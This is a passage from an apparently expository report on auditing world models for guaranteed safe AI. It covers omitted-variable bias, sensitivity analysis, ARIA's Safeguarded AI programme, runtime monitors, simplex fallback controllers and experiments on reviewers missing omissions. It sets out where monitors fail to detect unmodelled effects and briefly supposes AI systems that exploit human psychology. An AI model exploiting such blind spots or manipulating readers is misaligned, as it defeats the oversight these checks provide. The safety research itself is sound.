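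An auditor can notice that a coefficient is wrong without knowing the right value. The pneumonia team could set the asthma weight to zero or make it positive, but the data did not contain the risk for asthmatics who stay at home. In the invented hospital, a weight of zero would put that risk at about 11%, when the true risk is 17%.

The trace also exists only because someone fitted the model to data. A modeller who took β = +5 from a textbook and never mentioned intensive care would have written an equation with nothing odd in it. This matters for guaranteed safe AI, where a world model might be learned from data or written from the scientific literature. Omitted causes distort the coefficients of a learned model, but a written model may leave out a cause and still have every coefficient correct, so the omission shows up only when someone compares predictions with observations.

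### Checks that need data

An implausible coefficient is the only common warning sign that an auditor can spot without data, using only the model and some knowledge of the subject.

One of them looks at the *residuals*, the gaps between observed and predicted values. In the invented hospital, fitting the line forces the residuals to average zero among asthmatics and zero among everyone else, so a plot of residuals against asthma shows nothing. A plot against a variable outside the equation might show more. If one ward had no intensive care beds, its patients would die more often than predicted. An auditor who sorted the residuals by ward would see this, but she would still have to work out why. If every patient in the data had received the same care, no plot could show that care matters.

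A causal graph, which has an arrow from each cause to its effects, gives auditors another test. If *x* affects *y* only through *m*, and no hidden variable influences both *m* and *y*, then among cases with the same *m*, knowing *x* should not help to predict *y*. This property is called *conditional independence*. For example, a model in which only pH and alkalinity affect lead implies that water samples with equal pH and alkalinity have similar lead levels under either disinfectant. If the data show otherwise, the graph lacks an arrow or a hidden common cause. But the test works only if the modeller left out some arrows. A graph that joins every pair of variables implies no conditional independences, so auditors cannot use this test on the two-variable model of asthma and death.

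*Negative controls* are relations that ought to be zero. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for a control outcome: the treatment must not cause it, and it must share the sources of bias that might affect the real outcome. If the treatment still appears to affect the control outcome, something other than the treatment is producing the association.

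For example, many studies found that vaccinated old people died much less often during flu season than unvaccinated ones. *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors* (2006) followed 72,527 people aged 65 and over for eight years and made the same comparison outside the season, when a flu vaccine should do little. The figures are risks for vaccinated people relative to unvaccinated people, so 1 means no difference.

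| | Before flu season | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from any cause | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| Hospital admission for pneumonia or influenza | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

The apparent benefit was largest before there was any flu to prevent, which suggests that healthier people were more likely to get vaccinated. Adjusting for patients' recorded diagnoses moved the estimates further from 1. The bias could account for the whole difference during the flu season, though this doesn't prove that the vaccine had no effect. *Influenza Vaccine Effectiveness in the Elderly Based on Administrative Databases* found the same pattern among about 140,000 people in Manitoba, where adjustment again increased the apparent benefit. In the systematic review *Frequency and impact of confounding by indication and healthy vaccinee bias*, nearly half of the studies still showed significant benefits outside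 the flu season after adjustment.

A careful reader could have suspected this without any new data. The review notes that studies credited the vaccine with cutting deaths among the elderly by about 50%, while estimates attributed less than 10% of their deaths to flu. The effect was in the expected direction, so only someone who compared the two percentages would have objected.

A clean result on a negative control is weaker evidence than a failed one. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023) point out in *Negative controls* that opposing biases can cancel each other, and that a small bias in the control may accompany a large bias in the relation of interest. A failed control can also mislead, since measurement error or missing data might have caused the failure. When choosing a control, Bots and colleagues advise researchers to first list the unmeasured confounders it should detect, which is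 difficult when the concern is variables nobody has thought of. The flu researchers partly avoided this problem, because a comparison before flu season picks up any lasting difference in health, even one nobody has identified.

Bots and colleagues also describe a method from Schuemie and colleagues that uses many controls at once. The original paper used 37 in one study and 67 in another. The spread of the controls' estimates around zero effect shows how far bias typically moves a result in that kind of data, and researchers widen their uncertainty about the real effect to match. If the bias in the estimate of the real effect resembles the bias in the controls, an auditor could use this method to state a probability that better reflects possible bias, without identifying any missing cause.

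### How strong the missing variable would have to be

*Sensitivity analysis* calculates how strong an unmeasured variable's influence would have to be to overturn an estimate.

The simplest version uses the bias formula directly. Cinelli and Hazlett's example is a survey from Darfur, in western Sudan, where government aircraft and an allied militia attacked villages in 2003 and 2004. On an index of support for peace from 0 to 1, people injured in the attacks scored 0.097 higher than others of the same sex in the same village. But people in the centre of a village may have been injured more often and also held different views. If the injured were 25 percentage points more likely to live in the centre, then δ = 0.25, and the bias, γδ, accounts for the whole 0.097 difference only if living in the centre raises support for peace by about 0.4. Cinelli and Hazlett find an effect that large hard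 to believe in small, fairly uniform villages.

To cover variables that nobody has named, they propose the *robustness value*. Take the estimate's *t*-value (the estimate divided by its standard error) and the regression's degrees of freedom, df, which is roughly the number of observations minus the number of coefficients. With *f* = |*t*| / √df, the robustness value is

RV = ½(√(*f*⁴ + 4*f*²) − *f*²).

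In the Darfur study, *t* = 4.18 and df = 783, so *f* ≈ 0.149 and RV ≈ 0.139. A missing variable would reduce the estimate to zero if it explained 13.9% of the variation that the measured variables leave unexplained, both in who was injured and in attitudes. A variable that explained less than 13.9% of each could not do so. Explaining 7.6% of each would be enough to make the result statistically insignificant at the 5% level.

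Whether 13.9% is reassuring depends on how strong a missing variable could plausibly be. Cinelli and Hazlett argue that within a village, sex was probably the strongest influence on who was attacked, because the militia singled out women for sexual violence. A missing variable as strong as sex would leave 77% of the estimate, and one three times as strong would leave 32%.

For studies that report a *risk ratio* (RR), the risk in one group divided by the risk in another, researchers can use the *E-value*, which Ding and VanderWeele proposed:

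E = RR + √(RR(RR − 1)).

If RR = 2, then E = 2 + √2 ≈ 3.41. A missing variable could therefore fully explain a doubling of risk if it were linked to both the exposure and the outcome by risk ratios of 3.41, over and above the measured variables. The formula comes from a more general result that a missing variable linked to the exposure by a ratio *a* and to the outcome by a ratio *b* can produce an apparent risk ratio of at most *ab*/(*a* + *b* − 1). Setting *a* = *b* and solving for a limit of 2 gives 3.41. Unequal ratios, such as 2.5 and 6, can also give a limit of 2, but both must be greater than 2.

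The title of *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* (2015), which introduced this limit, is accurate for statements about how strong a confounder *must* be, but the paper says that other statements still need assumptions about the two ratios. The E-value sets the ratios equal to get a single number (*Bayesian Causal Inference*, 2022). *Sensitivity analysis for causality in observational studies for regulatory science* (2023) objects that E-values cannot handle complicated confounders made up of many variables. The mathematical limit still holds for such a confounder, but it is hard to see how anyone would judge its strength.

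Neither measure accounts for measurement error or biased selection of participants, and neither shows whether an omitted variable strong enough to explain the result exists. In the flu studies, the relative risk of 0.56 during the season, inverted to 1.79, gives an E-value of about 3. The comparison before the season suggests that some unrecorded difference in health, or a combination of differences with the same effect, was that strongly linked to both vaccination and death, though a researcher without that comparison might well have doubted it.

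Comparing a missing variable with a measured one can also mislead. Cinelli and Hazlett simulate data in which *x* has no effect on *y* and the omitted variable is exactly as strong as a measured one. The regression estimates an effect of 0.5. A common informal comparison implies that a missing variable of that strength would reduce the estimate only to 0.31, whereas their corrected calculation gives the correct answer of zero. They decline to set a threshold for a safe robustness value, because 15% could be reassuring when researchers know how people came to be treated but worrying when they don't. Random assignment removes most of this guesswork by making the imbalance zero on average.

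Many researchers skip formal sensitivity analysis. Cinelli and Hazlett reviewed quantitative papers published in three leading political science journals in 2017. Of the 64 that set out a causal strategy other than a randomised experiment, only four included such an analysis.

A robustness value has a further limitation for a world model, because it describes the conditions under which people collected the data, and an AI system's decisions can change those conditions. If a hospital starts to assign intensive care according to the model, the link between asthma and intensive care will no longer match the one in the old records.

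### Why an omitted effect leaves no trace

All these methods look for a missing influence on something the model contains. Now suppose that the model correctly includes *x*, *y* and the relation between them, but *x* also affects a quantity *w* that the model leaves out:

*y* = β*x* + *e*

*w* = κ*x* + *v*

If *w* has no influence on *x* or *y*, then the distribution of *x* and *y* does not depend on κ. The regression gives β without bias, and the residuals are pure noise. Any test that uses only *x* and *y* will therefore raise an alarm equally often whether *w* is severely harmed or unaffected. The same holds with any number of modelled variables, as long as *w* influences none of them.

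A hospital that sends more pneumonia patients home may save money without raising the death rate, while relatives give up work to nurse them. Records of patients' deaths would not show the relatives' lost work, no matter how many patients they covered, and the finding that the death rate did not rise could still have a high robustness value.

A clean set of tests should therefore lower the probability an auditor gives to omitted causes but barely change the probability she gives to omitted effects. Assuming the same detection rate for both would make her overconfident, as it did with misstatements and omissions.

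The argument no longer applies if *w* later affects a variable in the model. Exhausted relatives might bring patients back to hospital, and if the model includes readmissions, its predictions will start to fail. The omitted effect is then also an omitted cause of readmissions, and the tests can find it, though only after the relatives have been harmed.

Otherwise somebody has to measure *w* itself, which means choosing it from everything the decision might affect. Researchers who use negative controls sometimes measure such a quantity, because they look for outcomes that the treatment should not affect. But if one of these outcomes changes, they are supposed to suspect bias in the study, so they may dismiss a real effect that nobody expected.

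## Theory and practice: models built to allow for what they leave out

A modeller may be able to allow for what a model leaves out, even without being able to name it. This is Nora Ammann's main reply to critics of guaranteed safe AI. She now directs Safeguarded AI, a research programme on these proposals at ARIA, a British government funding agency. She accepts that no model matches the world perfectly, but argues that a safety proof needs only a model that never rules out something that can happen.

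Ammann's reply borrows a distinction from logic. A model is *sound* if everything that follows from it is true, and *complete* if everything true follows from it. She asks for soundness and gives up completeness. For example, the claim that a temperature will stay below 50 may be true and useful even though it doesn't give the exact temperature. A sound but incomplete model also doesn't need full data on the world's starting state, which answers one of the critics' objections.

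### What soundness promises

A deterministic model gives one next state for each state *x* and action *u*. A *nondeterministic* model gives a set of possible next states, *F*(*x*, *u*), and attaches no probabilities to them. Since the real world has far more variables than any model, write *m*(*s*) for the values of the model's variables when the world is in state *s*. The model is a *sound over-approximation* if, whenever action *u* can take the world from *s* to *s*′,

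*m*(*s*′) ∈ *F*(*m*(*s*), *u*).

The set must include everything that can happen, though it may also include things that never do. If the verifier shows that every sequence of states allowed by *F* meets the safety specification, the real sequence meets it too, because it is one of them.

Modellers can treat probabilities in the same way. They specify a set of probability distributions over what happens next, 𝒫, instead of choosing one. The model is sound if the true distribution belongs to 𝒫, and the verifier has to show that P(harm) ≤ δ for every distribution in the set. Suppose engineers know only that a valve sticks in at most 1% of hours, and that a stuck valve causes an overflow at most 5% of the time. The lowest bound they can prove is the worst case in their set, a 0.05% chance of overflow per hour. Economists call uncertainty *Knightian* when nobody can put a probability on it. In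 *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann wants a modelling language that can express both Knightian uncertainty and ordinary probabilities.

In the harm sum from earlier, *p*δ + (1 − *p*)*h*, a wider set raises *p*, the chance that the model is adequate. But the verifier can't prove that the real world stays inside the set.

The definition also applies only to the quantities that *m* keeps, so soundness protects against omitted causes but not omitted effects, such as lead in a model of Washington's water that includes only pathogens and by-products.

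### A tank with a leak

Take a tank whose water level must stay between 20 and 80 cm. Every hour a controller reads the level *x* and pumps water in or out, changing the level by an amount *u* of at most 10 cm. Rain and uneven inflow add a disturbance *w*, so the next level is

*x*⁺ = *x* + *u* + *w*, with |*w*| ≤ *W*.

The modeller claims only that *w* stays within its limit, *W*. For the next level to be safe for every *w* within that limit, the target *x* + *u* must lie between 20 + *W* and 80 − *W*. With *W* = 5, the controller can aim for any level from 25 to 75 cm.

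Suppose that ordinary disturbances never exceed 3 cm, and that the tank has a leak nobody knows about. If the leak lowers the level by 2 cm an hour, the total disturbance lies between −5 and +1 cm, and the proof still covers it even though the model omits the leak. If the leak lowers the level by 4 cm an hour, the total can reach −7 cm, and when the controller aims at 25 cm, the level may fall to 18. Aiming at 50 cm would still be safe, but a planner that saves on pumping by keeping the tank as low as the proof permits would choose 25.

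The leaking water might also carry a chemical into a neighbour's well. The model has no variable for the well, so the proof about the water level stays correct however badly the leak contaminates the well. A modeller could add the contamination as a variable and allow it to take any value. That model would be sound, but the verifier could never prove that an action keeps contamination below a limit. To make that proof possible, somebody has to think of the well and also know enough to rule out some levels of contamination.

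A cautious modeller might respond by making *W* larger, but each increase leaves the controller with fewer actions that it can prove safe.

| *W* (cm per hour) | Targets that are safe for the next hour (cm) | How long a controller starting at 50 cm can guarantee safety |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 23–77 | Indefinitely |
| 5 | 25–75 | Indefinitely |
| 10 | 30–70 | Indefinitely |
| 12 | 32–68 | 10 hours |
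| 20 | 40–60 | 2 hours |
| 30 | 50 only | 1 hour |
| More than 30 | None | Not at all |

Above 10 cm an hour, the pump may not keep up with the disturbance, so the guarantee holds only for a limited time. Ammann argues that guarantees over short periods would still be very useful if the system shuts down or switches to a safe mode when the proof for the next period fails. This works for a tank that someone can drain or isolate.

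In Washington, this approach would have been too restrictive. Suppose planners had predicted lead from pH and alkalinity and added a disturbance with a limit. The 90th percentile for lead was 12 µg/L in 1999 and 75 µg/L in 2001–2002, so a limit wide enough to cover the rise would have been about 63 µg/L, more than four times the federal action level of 15 µg/L. The verifier would have rejected every disinfectant, including the chlorine already in use. The planners could have set a wide limit for chloramine and a narrow one for chlorine, but only if they had suspected that the disinfectant affected lead.

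### The dispute over whether useful bounds exist

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, whose talk had criticised the approach for moving the problem into the world model, attacked Ammann's reply on this point. He called it "risible" to claim that people can build sound over-approximations that still let the verifier prove something useful. He also complained that advocates discuss feasibility using examples from closed, well-understood domains, but argue that the method matters by pointing to AI systems that act far outside those domains. He wanted to see a demonstration project and called the approach vaporware. Another participant thought this was unfair, because the founding paper was less than a year old and ARIA was funding projects that would serve as tests.

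Ammann thinks the approach suits electrical grids, supply chains and other non-chaotic systems that scientists understand well. She thinks it is poorly suited to chatbots and to anything that depends on what particular individuals will do.

Her most ambitious example is a test to guarantee that a virus can't infect people. It would compare every protein the virus codes for with every protein on the surface of human cells, and model whether any pair would let the virus in. The model would cover only a tiny patch of cell membrane, not a whole body. She accepts that the test would also reject some useful gene therapies. It would need a complete list of the surface proteins and a reliable limit on how each pair can interact, which is where Hatfield-Dodds's doubt applies. A virus that destroyed wheat could pass, because the test covers only human cells.

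Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the founding paper, defended a simpler version. He answered Hatfield-Dodds's objection about DNA synthesis machines by saying nobody had proposed computing which sequences are safe. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine makes nothing else. This is feasible because it treats every unlisted sequence as dangerous. But the safety of the listed sequences then depends on the board's judgment, and the board reviews specific proposals before anyone knows their effects.

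The sharpest exchange was about human psychology. Ammann intends the approach for AI systems that may be unsafe to talk to because they could model and exploit people's minds. A critic who broadly agreed with Hatfield-Dodds asked how anyone would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology, or specify that an AI system must not exploit it. A model that allowed for every possible reaction to a message would be sound, but under that model any message could lead to any act, so no message would pass the check.

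Ammann's design is meant to avoid the need to model the reader. The AI system must supply a solution and prove that it is correct and unique. It can then only give that answer or decline, so it has at most one bit with which to influence anyone. The critic had anticipated this and asked what fraction of economically valuable work consists of tasks with provably unique solutions. The restriction also limits only the system's choice between answers, so it doesn't prevent harm if people carry out the unique answer and it has an effect that the model omits.

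Neither side counted the domains in which useful bounds exist, so the dispute remains open. The tank example suggests that whether a domain has useful bounds depends on how large the unmodelled disturbances get and how far normal operation is from harm.

### Runtime monitors

Ammann's example of a useful abstraction is the simulation in which Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot. The contact between soft rubber and ball was the hardest part to model, but adding three springs made the simulation good enough for the robot to beat most people. Nobody has proved a limit on the simulation's error, so Ammann proposes adding a *runtime monitor*, which compares observations with what the model allows during operation and triggers a safe fallback when they don't match. Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring is an excellent idea but says it would be pointless for anyone who really had a guarantee.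 He is right if the guarantee is unconditional. But a proof that depends on a model leaves the term (1 − *p*)*h*, and a monitor can reduce *h* by stopping some failures before they cause harm.

The ModelPlex method derives the monitor from the verified model. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) explains how it works.

1. Before operation, engineers prove that every run of the model that starts within stated assumptions stays safe.
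2. They derive a formula that relates two successive readings and is true only if some run of the model could lead from the first reading to the second. A further proof shows that the derivation is correct.
3. During operation, a program puts each new pair of readings into the formula.
4. If the formula is true, the safety proof applies to the new state. If it is false, the proof no longer shows anything about the real system, and a fallback controller takes over.

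For example, if a model describes a quantity that can only grow, a reading of 2 followed by a reading of 3 may be compatible with the model, but any fall is not. For the tank, the formula is |*x*⁺ − *x* − *u*| ≤ 5.

The monitor never sounds an alarm for the leak of 2 cm an hour, which the proof already covers. With the leak of 4 cm, it sounds an alarm in any hour when the ordinary disturbance is below −1. If disturbances are spread evenly between −3 and +3 and independent from hour to hour, this happens in a third of hours, so the first alarm takes three hours on average. That leaves plenty of time at a target of 50 cm. But at a target of 25 cm, the level drops below 20 cm exactly when the total disturbance is below −5, so the first alarm and the first violation come in the same hour.

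Mitsch and Platzer stress that what happens in a physical system can't be undone. A monitor that checked whether a self-driving car was at least a foot from the next car would sound its alarm when a crash was already unavoidable. Their monitors instead check that the car has room to stop at its present speed. This gives early warning of dangers that the model describes, such as too little room to brake, but the monitor can respond to a missing mechanism only after that mechanism changes a reading.

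Their theorems about fallback reflect the same difference. If a controller makes a bad decision, the monitor can replace that decision before it reaches the motors, which keeps the system safe. The monitor can detect a mismatch between the model and the real physics only from its effects, but the theorem for that case assumes that the fallback acts as soon as the mismatch starts and that the system obeys the model's physics from then on. The second assumption fails for a leak, which continues after the fallback controller takes over.

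A monitor is also limited by what its sensors can measure. Mitsch and Platzer note that a system often can't measure the variables that determine whether its model is accurate, so the monitor has to infer them from how other variables change. If contamination of the well affects no sensor reading, the monitor can't infer it and could run for years without raising an alarm.

### Switching to a simpler controller

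The fallback usually follows the *simplex architecture*, which has three parts. An advanced controller, possibly a neural network, normally runs the system, although nobody has proved it safe. A simpler baseline controller, which has been proved safe, serves as the backup. A decision module watches the system and switches to the baseline controller before the advanced one can put the system in a state from which it can't recover. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from hitting the ground. Its backup is a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and pulls up.

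Provably safe baseline controllers can be hard to build. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need for one by checking plans during operation. At each step, the advanced controller proposes a command, and the baseline controller proposes a sequence that starts with that command and ends in a safe state. For a self-driving car, the sequence might end with the car stopped at the side of the road. The decision module accepts the sequence only if the system would stay within its safety limits forever under every disturbance *w* in the model. Otherwise, it continues with the last sequence it accepted.

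Safety then follows by induction. The system starts with a safe sequence, and the decision module replaces it only with another safe one. A module that rejected every proposal would also satisfy this theorem, so Mehmood and colleagues then prove that if both controllers and the module perform well enough, the advanced controller's commands always go through. In one case study, groups of simulated F-16s collided when neural networks flew them directly. Under black-box simplex, 15 aircraft stayed 1,500 feet apart while crossing a circle.

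This protects strongly against a bad controller but much less against a bad model, because the decision module uses the model to predict where each sequence leads. Mehmood and colleagues assume an accurate model and don't consider that overly burdensome, since conventional control theory assumes one too. If the real disturbance is larger than the model allows, the module can accept a sequence that leads to a crash, and nothing in its prediction would trigger an alarm. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) contrasts this approach with ModelPlex, whose monitors also check that the system's behaviour complies with the whole model. Engineers can combine the two, as Mitsch and Platzer do, so that a mismatch between the behaviour and the model triggers the switch.

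Ammann likes black-box simplex because the verifier only has to show that the system can recover, which is easier than specifying safety in general. But engineers still have to define the states it should recover to. For example, a car's model may classify the roadside as safe even though the hot exhaust could ignite dry grass there, because the model has no variable for the grass.

### Testing the model against records

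Engineers can also use *conformance testing*, which compares a model with recorded behaviour before an AI system relies on it. They check whether the model allows each reading in the records to follow the one before it. The test can use the same formula as a ModelPlex monitor, but it is the only one of these checks that can reveal an omitted cause from observations before the new system acts.

It can do so only if the records cover a time when the cause was active. Suppose the tank has a crack at 70 cm, and its operators have always kept the level between 40 and 60 cm. Years of readings will agree with the model. An AI system that fills the tank to 75 cm when electricity is cheap will make the crack leak for the first time. The old records can't reveal the crack, but a runtime monitor might detect the leak within an hour.

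Even if conditions stay constant, engineers who find no mismatch in 1,000 independent hours can conclude only that mismatches occur in fewer than about 0.3% of hours, with 95% confidence. The earlier example, a 99% guarantee over 1,000 steps, required an error rate of about 10⁻⁵ per step. To support that rate with hourly readings, engineers would need about 300,000 hours without a mismatch, or 34 years.

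Conformance tests miss effects outside the model for the same reason monitors do. Records of the tank's level match the model whether or not the neighbour's well is clean.

### Assurance for causal world models

The safety engineers who build such checks increasingly treat the assumptions behind a proof as things to record and monitor. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025) formally defines a guarantee proved about a model as holding for the real system if the assumptions hold for that model in that setting. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes that developers tie each safety claim to its evidence and assumptions, and record during operation whether the assumptions still hold. An auditor would then see which assumptions each claim depends on, instead of just a verdict of "safe". This would help her only with omissions that had been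 declared.

Jie Zou and others at the University of York apply this thinking to causal models. In *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026) argues that learned world models are built for prediction, which is not enough for assurance. A predictive model may learn that poor visibility goes with collisions, but an engineer also needs to know how worse visibility would affect safety and whether the conditions under which she tested the vehicle still hold. Zou finds that the models often leave out operational assumptions, causal dependencies and safety limits.

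*Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos, Shahbeigi Roudposhti and four others, 2026) proposes world models that describe the conditions, in the environment and in the system itself, under which an autonomous system can operate safely. To describe these conditions, it adds logical constraints and probabilities to structural causal models, in which an equation gives each variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term. Engineers can use the resulting model to trace hazards and derive safety requirements, and the paper illustrates both uses with examples from autonomous driving.

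A causal model of this kind gives an auditor more to check than a predictor does, because she can test its missing arrows against data. Its noise terms can also absorb omitted causes if the causes are small and unrelated to one another. But engineers have to choose the variables, and worked examples can't show whether people find more missing hazards with the method than without it. Zou and colleagues themselves include runtime monitoring to counteract what they call "residual AI model insufficiencies".

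*Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) states that better calibrated probabilities can't recover a hazard that the model's hypotheses exclude. This is true of the model's own outputs, though an auditor outside the model can still lower her stated confidence. The paper proposes a design that checks whether current evidence supports the model's premises. If the evidence doesn't support them, the system gathers more data, hands over the decision or declines to act.

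Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026), in *CausalNav*, tested a controller that can decline in this way. It uses a graph of how actions change the system's state, and stops relying on the graph when it can't certify that the graph is reliable. They compared it with nine other designs on two standard tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a pendulum, after changing the physical parameters. Over 200 runs, their controller had the best average rank. A model's accuracy didn't predict how useful it was for control, and they credit certified abstention, not better prediction, with making the model safe to deploy. These are toy problems, though, and a changed parameter is closer to a misstatement than to a missing variable. The controller also started with the right state variables, which the designer of a world model for an open environment has to work out.

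### How ARIA's programme has changed

ARIA's £59 million programme is the main attempt to put guaranteed safe AI into practice. Its original plan, from early 2024, had strands for modelling tools, machine learning and applications. The applications were meant to show that advanced AI can do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

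In late 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning strand. David Dalrymple, the founding paper's first author and the programme's director at the time, explained why in ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). AI had advanced faster than he expected, and he now thought that many of the capabilities the strand was meant to develop would soon arrive without it. He also now thought it more likely than not that he would select none of the teams applying. The £18 million set aside for the strand went to the modelling tools.

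ARIA then dropped a planned funding call for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment, and made cybersecurity the main focus. *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's web page, explains that the original applications were meant to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than general-purpose chat, and that rapid progress had since disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. ARIA judged the need for guaranteed tools most acute and urgent in cybersecurity. Dalrymple also mentioned that feedback comes faster in information technology. In the revised thesis, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would work on making society more resilient instead. She also points to an earlier American programme, HACMS, whose verified software withstood sustained attack by testers, including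 on a crewed helicopter.

None of these stated reasons concerns missing variables or mechanisms, so the change of direction isn't evidence that omissions made the original plan unworkable. The change means ARIA will produce less evidence about world models of physical systems than it first intended. The existing cyber-physical projects will continue to their planned end, and Ammann still hopes to move into energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature.

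The thesis keeps several of the defences against incomplete models. Ammann lists runtime monitoring as an extra protection, and describes systems that combine a main controller, a monitor and a backup. For models of epidemics, ecosystems and economies, where the causal structure is uncertain, she suggests that verifiers may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. She also expects that as machines take over the search for proofs, trust will depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to audit. The programme is therefore funding tools that show auditors edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

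## Controlled experiments: do reviewers notice what is missing?

Tools can show auditors more of a model's assumptions, but a person still has to notice that something is missing. In the worked example of a clean audit, auditors caught 10% of undeclared omissions, a figure chosen only for illustration. Experimenters can measure real rates because they know what is missing from a diagram, formula or program and can count how many people notice. Their participants judged car faults, apartment prices and short computer programs. These are much simpler than a world model, so the rates may not apply to audits of world models, but the experiments show which conditions help people notice a gap.

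### Removing branches from a fault tree

A *fault tree* is a diagram that starts with a failure and branches into its possible causes. Engineers use fault trees for systems such as nuclear reactors, which are too new to have useful accident statistics. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested how people's estimates depend on what a tree includes, using the example of a car that won't start. They described the main comparison again in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980).

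Three groups of college students each saw a different tree of reasons a car might fail to start. The first tree had six named branches: the battery, the starting system, the ignition system, the fuel system, other engine problems, and mischief. The second left out the starting system, the ignition system and mischief, and the third left out the other three. Every tree also had a category called "all other problems", and the instructions warned that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility. The students imagined 100 trips delayed by a car that failed to start, and estimated how many of the delays each category caused.

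Students who allowed fully for the missing branches would have moved those branches' share into "all other problems". The group with the full tree gave that category 7.8% and the starting, ignition and mischief branches a combined 39%. For students who didn't see those three branches, "all other problems" should therefore have risen sixfold, to 46.8%, but it only doubled.

| | Full tree | Pruned tree, expected | Pruned tree, observed |
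|---|---|---|---|
| Battery, fuel and other engine problems | 53% | 53% | roughly 85% |
| Starting, ignition and mischief | 39% | not shown | not shown |
| All other problems | 8% | 47% | roughly 15% |

The students moved only about a fifth of the missing share to "all other problems" and gave the rest to the branches they could see. In a second study, which had the same result, people who saw a pruned tree also thought the car was less likely to fail at all. An auditor who reasoned this way about a world model would think a system safer because its modellers had listed fewer ways for it to fail.

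Expertise helped very little. When the researchers repeated the study with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. The participants knew about the missing causes, as any mechanic knows that ignition systems fail, but they didn't think of them or didn't give them enough weight. The role of Pb(IV) in Washington's pipes was a harder case, because hardly anyone knew about it.

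The experiment is most relevant to the premise that auditors don't lower their confidence enough. A modeller who reserves some probability for "anything outside my set of models" is making the same kind of estimate as someone filling in an "all other problems" box. If she relies on intuition, she will probably reserve too little. A general warning that the model is incomplete may not help much, since the students had one in front of them.

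But the expected figure of 46.8% comes from other students' guesses, and nobody compared either group's answers with repair records. Slovic and colleagues observe that just discussing an unlikely hazard can make it seem more likely, regardless of the evidence. The students with the full tree may therefore have given too much weight to vandals, which would make 46.8% too high. The experiment still shows that people with the same background gave incompatible answers depending on which causes they were shown.

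The task directed people's attention to what the tree lacked, since they had to put a number on "all other problems", but nobody asked them to name any of those problems. A mechanic asked "what has this diagram left out?" might well have answered "the ignition" at once. An auditor might also do better if he has to list specific omissions instead of only estimating their share.

### Forgetting, ambiguous labels and trust

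Someone could assign too little probability to "all other problems" without forgetting anything. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations for why people underestimate this category.

The psychologists who ran the original study favoured *availability* as the explanation. This is the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Readers have to think of examples for a missing branch themselves, whereas a printed branch lists them.

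Another explanation is *ambiguity*. Suppose a student thinks of a corroded cable between the battery and the starter motor. If her tree has no branch for the starting system, she may count the cable as a battery problem. The experimenter would then score the fault as forgotten, even though she remembered it. To the extent that this happens, the effect is an artefact of how people sort causes into categories.

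The last explanation is *credibility*. People may reasonably assume that whoever drew the tree included the main causes, and so infer that anything left out is rare.

Russo and Kolzow varied the credibility of the cover story, and observed separately how people thought of causes and how they sorted them into categories. They found that availability broadly distorts estimates of likelihood. Ambiguity adds to the problem whenever the designer of a fault tree can't remove it. Participants had clear expectations of what a credible tree looks like, but credibility accounted for none of the shortfall.

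So part of the effect can come from the sorting, but this part can still do harm in an audit. A model of drinking water might have a variable called "water quality", which its equations treat as the level of pathogens and by-products. An auditor who remembers lead could assume that this variable covers it and pass a model that omits it. Precise definitions would prevent this mistake, and writing them takes little work compared with searching for unknown mechanisms.

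Russo and Kolzow's result on credibility also suggests that telling auditors to be suspicious wouldn't, on its own, bring the missing causes to mind. It would help if people neglected the missing branches because they trusted the tree's authors, but the result counts against that explanation.

If availability is the main cause, a better remedy is for auditors to list what could go wrong before they open the model, so that its variables can't influence what they remember. They can then ask the modellers about each item the model lacks. The list can contain only what the auditors know, but it can be useful without the full mechanism. In 2000, an auditor might have written "pipes" without having heard of Pb(IV). If the modellers had replied that they hadn't modelled the pipes, they would have declared the omission, and somebody could have arranged to test for lead more often after the switch.

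### Seeing a model's formula

In a fault-tree experiment, people look at a list of causes, but a world model also has equations. Advocates of world models hope that auditors who can read those equations will catch mistakes they would miss in a black box. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this hope in four experiments with 3,800 laypeople in total.

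The participants estimated the prices of apartments in a New York neighbourhood with help from a formula that the researchers had fitted to real sales. They saw eight features of each apartment, including its floor area and its numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. The formula used only bathrooms and floor area for some participants, and all eight features for others. Some could read the formula and its coefficients, while others saw a black box that gave only a price. The first experiment, with 1,250 participants, also included a group that had no formula.

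All versions of the model gave the same rounded price for nearly every apartment, so any difference in how people behaved came from what the researchers had shown them about the model.

The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and did not include the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. This hardly mattered for ordinary apartments, but the last two in the test were unusual. One was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, and the other was an invented one with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula valued the three bathrooms at $1.05 million, although someone in a one-bedroom apartment has little use for a third. The formula had an omitted cause, and the participants had all the information they needed to notice it.

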